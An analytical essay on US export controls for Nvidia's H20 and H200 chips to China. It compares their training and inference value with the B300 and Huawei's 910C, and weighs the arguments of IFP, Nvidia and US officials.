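The argument that the H20 adds little to frontier training has three premises:

- A frontier model's capability comes mainly from training, and above all from pretraining.
- The H20 does too little arithmetic to contribute much to that training.
- Running finished models for users does not help make better ones.

The 2023 rule is the closest to an official version of this view, because the Bureau set its limits with training in mind and did not limit memory bandwidth. Nvidia defended the H20 on other grounds, with a representative telling The National (2025) that the chip "does not enhance anyone's military capabilities" and helps America win the support of developers. In AFP's *Nvidia chief says H20 chip shipments to China not a security concern* (2025), Jensen Huang called the shipments "great" for both Beijing and Washington.

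The premise about the H20's arithmetic is a claim about hardware, and tests support it for a single chip. In pretraining, an H20 delivers only 14% to 20% of an H200's performance. The Institute for Progress, which wanted H20 exports stopped, agrees that the chip is not particularly fast at training.

A large enough shipment can still add a lot of training capacity. By April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. Together, those chips have about the same peak arithmetic speed as 200,000 H200s, which makes the order about the size of xAI's Colossus cluster, which had 200,000 GPUs. The Institute describes the order as over six times the size of Colossus, but that comparison counts chips, not computing power.

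Tencent may already have trained a large model on H20s. Its code repository for Hunyuan-Large, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOPs to train, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, mentions the chip. But the repository's instructions cover only fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training, so they don't establish which chips Tencent used for pretraining. The Institute calculates that the run would have taken four to nine months on an H20 cluster below the supercomputer limit, and infers that Tencent probably had a larger cluster.

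Some opponents of H20 sales rejected the argument on these grounds. According to S&P Global, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote in July 2025 that Chinese companies training AI systems on H20s would be a "strategic threat".

Running models can now improve later ones, because reinforcement learning depends on rollouts, the outputs a model generates for training. Using H20s to serve users can also free faster chips for training.

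### Inference as a source of capability

Venkat Somala argued for controlling the H20 in ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* in March 2025, and the Institute for Progress did so a month later. Their case has three premises:

- Inference now helps create capability, because developers use it for reinforcement learning, synthetic training data and long reasoning at run time.
- The H20 is very good at inference.
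- Chinese companies can't get enough comparable chips elsewhere.

Reinforcement learning relies heavily on inference, because generating rollouts takes most of the GPU time. Reinforcement learning's share of total training compute is less certain.

Somala adds that China's fragmented computing infrastructure becomes more useful as inference grows in importance. The rollout experiments support this, because clusters in different data centres can generate rollouts for the same model.

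The evidence for the H20's inference speed is weaker. The Institute says that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference, citing the 2023 estimate by Patel and colleagues. Former officials who opposed the sales made a similar claim in a letter quoted in The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia's H20 chip will aid China's military AI*. The claim holds for some work, but in the DeepSeek serving tests an H100 generated about three times as many tokens as an H20.

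The Institute for Progress (IFP) says the H20 is far more powerful at inference than any chip from a non-American company, but it also says Huawei's Ascend 910C reportedly reaches 60% of the H100's inference performance. If that figure holds for DeepSeek models, the 910C would run them nearly twice as fast as the H20. IFP's later comparison with the H200 implies that the 910C has about five times the H20's 8-bit arithmetic rate and 80% of its memory bandwidth.

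The case for controlling the H20 therefore depends more on how many chips Huawei can make than on how good they are. In April 2025 the Institute estimated that Huawei had enough stockpiled parts for about a million 910Cs, fewer than the number of H20s the three companies had ordered. It also expected Chinese demand to far exceed Huawei's supply. If so, the H20s would add to China's capacity even though each one is slower than Huawei's chip at some work.

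The Institute proposed controlling inference chips either by restricting any data-centre chip packaged with memory that would need a licence on its own, or by adding memory bandwidth to the existing limits. Either change would have covered the H20. But bandwidth alone overstates the H20's value, while TPP alone understates it for most decode-heavy work. A rule that uses both, as the January 2026 rule does, can better distinguish the two chips.

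Any fixed limit also gives manufacturers a target to design for. Nvidia kept the H20 1.3% under a TPP limit. A chip with 3% less memory bandwidth than the H20 would be only about 3% slower on work limited by bandwidth.

### The H200 as a modest concession

The argument for selling the H200 has these premises:

- The H200 is a generation behind the chips that American companies can buy.
- That gap is large enough to preserve the American lead.
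- Sales strengthen the American technology industry.

The Trump administration's policy follows this reasoning, though its officials have mostly emphasised the last point. Trump said that no other country would get the most advanced chips, then approved the H200. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department said that sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as quoted in the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

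Although the H200 is an older chip, about 29,000 of them could complete a frontier-sized pretraining run in 100 days. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in August, enough for each company to perform 3.4 × 10^25 FLOPs in the same time, nearly as much as was used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The 900,000 H200s that IAPS estimates the rule would allow have three to four times the pretraining value of all the H20s installed by the end of 2025.

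IFP compared the H200 with the B300 in December 2025 and found a fairly small gap, which supports its argument for tighter controls. The H200 provides about 70% as much FP8 arithmetic per dollar as the B300, and an H200 cluster costs about 50% more than a B300 cluster with equal training performance. For inference, IFP's estimates range from near parity to a fivefold disadvantage for the H200.

The training estimate roughly follows from IFP's assumptions. A server with eight B300s does 36 petaflop/s in FP8 and one with eight H200s does 16, so matching one B300 server takes 2.25 H200 servers. Together, those rent for $50.81 an hour, compared with $41.24 for the B300 server.

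| Cost | Share of B300 cluster's cost | H200 cost relative to B300 | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.23 | 0.87 |
| Networking | 19% | 2.25 | 0.43 |
| Energy | 10% | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Total | 100% | – | 1.45 |

The H200 cluster costs 45% more, before counting any extra layers of network switches. Much of the difference comes from networking, because the H200 cluster has more chips to connect.

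The premium would rise to about 60% if the B300's FP8 rate were 5,000 TFLOP/s, the figure IFP gives elsewhere in the same report, instead of the 4,500 used here. Chinese buyers might also pay more than these rental prices, because the US government takes 25% of the proceeds from H200 sales. If Nvidia passed on the full charge and server prices rose by a third, the premium would be about 75%.

### FP4 training

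IFP's training comparison assumes that developers calculate in FP8. A B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, and the H200 can't use FP4 for arithmetic. IFP estimates that if American developers trained entirely in FP4, an H200 cluster would provide 20% as much performance per dollar as a B300 cluster.

A developer might do only some of a run's arithmetic in FP4 and the rest in FP8. The table extends the calculation above to such runs.

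| Share of arithmetic in FP4 | B300 speed-up | Cost of an equal H200 cluster, relative to B300 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 4.4 |

In December 2025, IFP knew of no flagship model whose training used Blackwell's full FP4 speed. Nvidia had reported promising results with a 12-billion-parameter model. OpenAI had used FP4 in training its open model GPT-OSS, but mixed it with higher-precision formats, so the arithmetic ran at FP8 speed. Google and Anthropic relied on other chips, which did not support 4-bit training.

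Newer models are not proof that this has changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, stores its main cache in FP4, but that doesn't make training arithmetic faster. IFP's 50% premium is a reasonable estimate only for developers who still train in FP8. For a developer who does most of the arithmetic in FP4, the H200 would be two to four times as expensive to use as a B300, and allowing its export would be a much smaller concession.

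### Inference and large NVLink groups

Nvidia advertises the GB200, a Blackwell product, as 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference. IFP divides this by three factors:

30 / (2 × 3.5 × 2.5) ≈ 1.7

Dividing by 2 removes the benefit of FP4 arithmetic, dividing by 3.5 removes the benefit of faster links among many chips, and dividing by 2.5 accounts for the H200's lower price. By this calculation, the GB200 is only 1.7 times as cost-effective as the H200.

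The adjustment for links between chips is the most doubtful. A GB200 system connects 72 chips by NVLink, while H200 systems connect eight. IFP notes that Nvidia once marketed a Hopper system with 256 linked chips, and suggests that Chinese engineers might be able to build something similar. It also acknowledges that this system no longer appears to be on sale and that Nvidia now describes the same switch as supporting only eight chips.

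Many jobs don't need such large groups. IFP found little or no penalty for dense models, small mixture-of-experts models, or large mixture-of-experts models whose users accept slow answers. For large mixture-of-experts models at normal commercial speeds, industry experts told IFP that the H200 would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much for the same work.

The gap may be wider for AI agents. In Epoch AI's newer index, a GB300 has about 25 times the H100's capacity for running them. Dividing by IFP's price factor of 2.5 gives about a tenfold advantage per dollar. The advantage over an H200 would be smaller, because the H200 has more memory than the H100.

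### Questions that specifications can't settle

Nvidia defends exports largely by pointing to what would happen if it left the Chinese market. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding China "is a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On this view, selling American chips keeps Chinese developers using American technology and reduces demand for Huawei's chips.

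IFP replies that China will pursue self-sufficiency whatever the United States sells it. Because Chinese factories can't meet demand, IFP expects imported chips to add to China's computing power without replacing domestic ones. It estimated that unrestricted H200 sales would cut the American advantage in computing power produced in 2026 from 21–49 times to 1.2–6.7 times.

Events have not fully supported either side. IFP expected Chinese companies to buy many H200s, noting that Beijing had not restricted the chips. Beijing later withheld approval for large-scale imports. This kept these imports from adding to China's computing power, but it also suggests that Beijing won't let its companies depend on Nvidia just because Washington allows the sales.

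Researchers also disagree about how long chip controls can work. David Feith, in a piece for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argues that frontier AI increasingly rewards scale and that China is falling further behind. He puts Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best, and says the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It recommends combining export controls with other measures, such as limits on access to AI models. Benchmarks can measure the gap between two chips, but they can't show how quickly smuggling or better algorithms will make up for it.

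Benchmarks also can't show whether a chip will be used for military purposes, because an H20 or H200 runs a military model as fast as a civilian one of the same design. The former officials warned that H20s would support autonomous weapons and surveillance, while Nvidia denied that the chip would help any military. The laboratory tests in the January 2026 rule can confirm a chip's speed and memory, but the restrictions on military use depend on exporters' checks and buyers' honesty.
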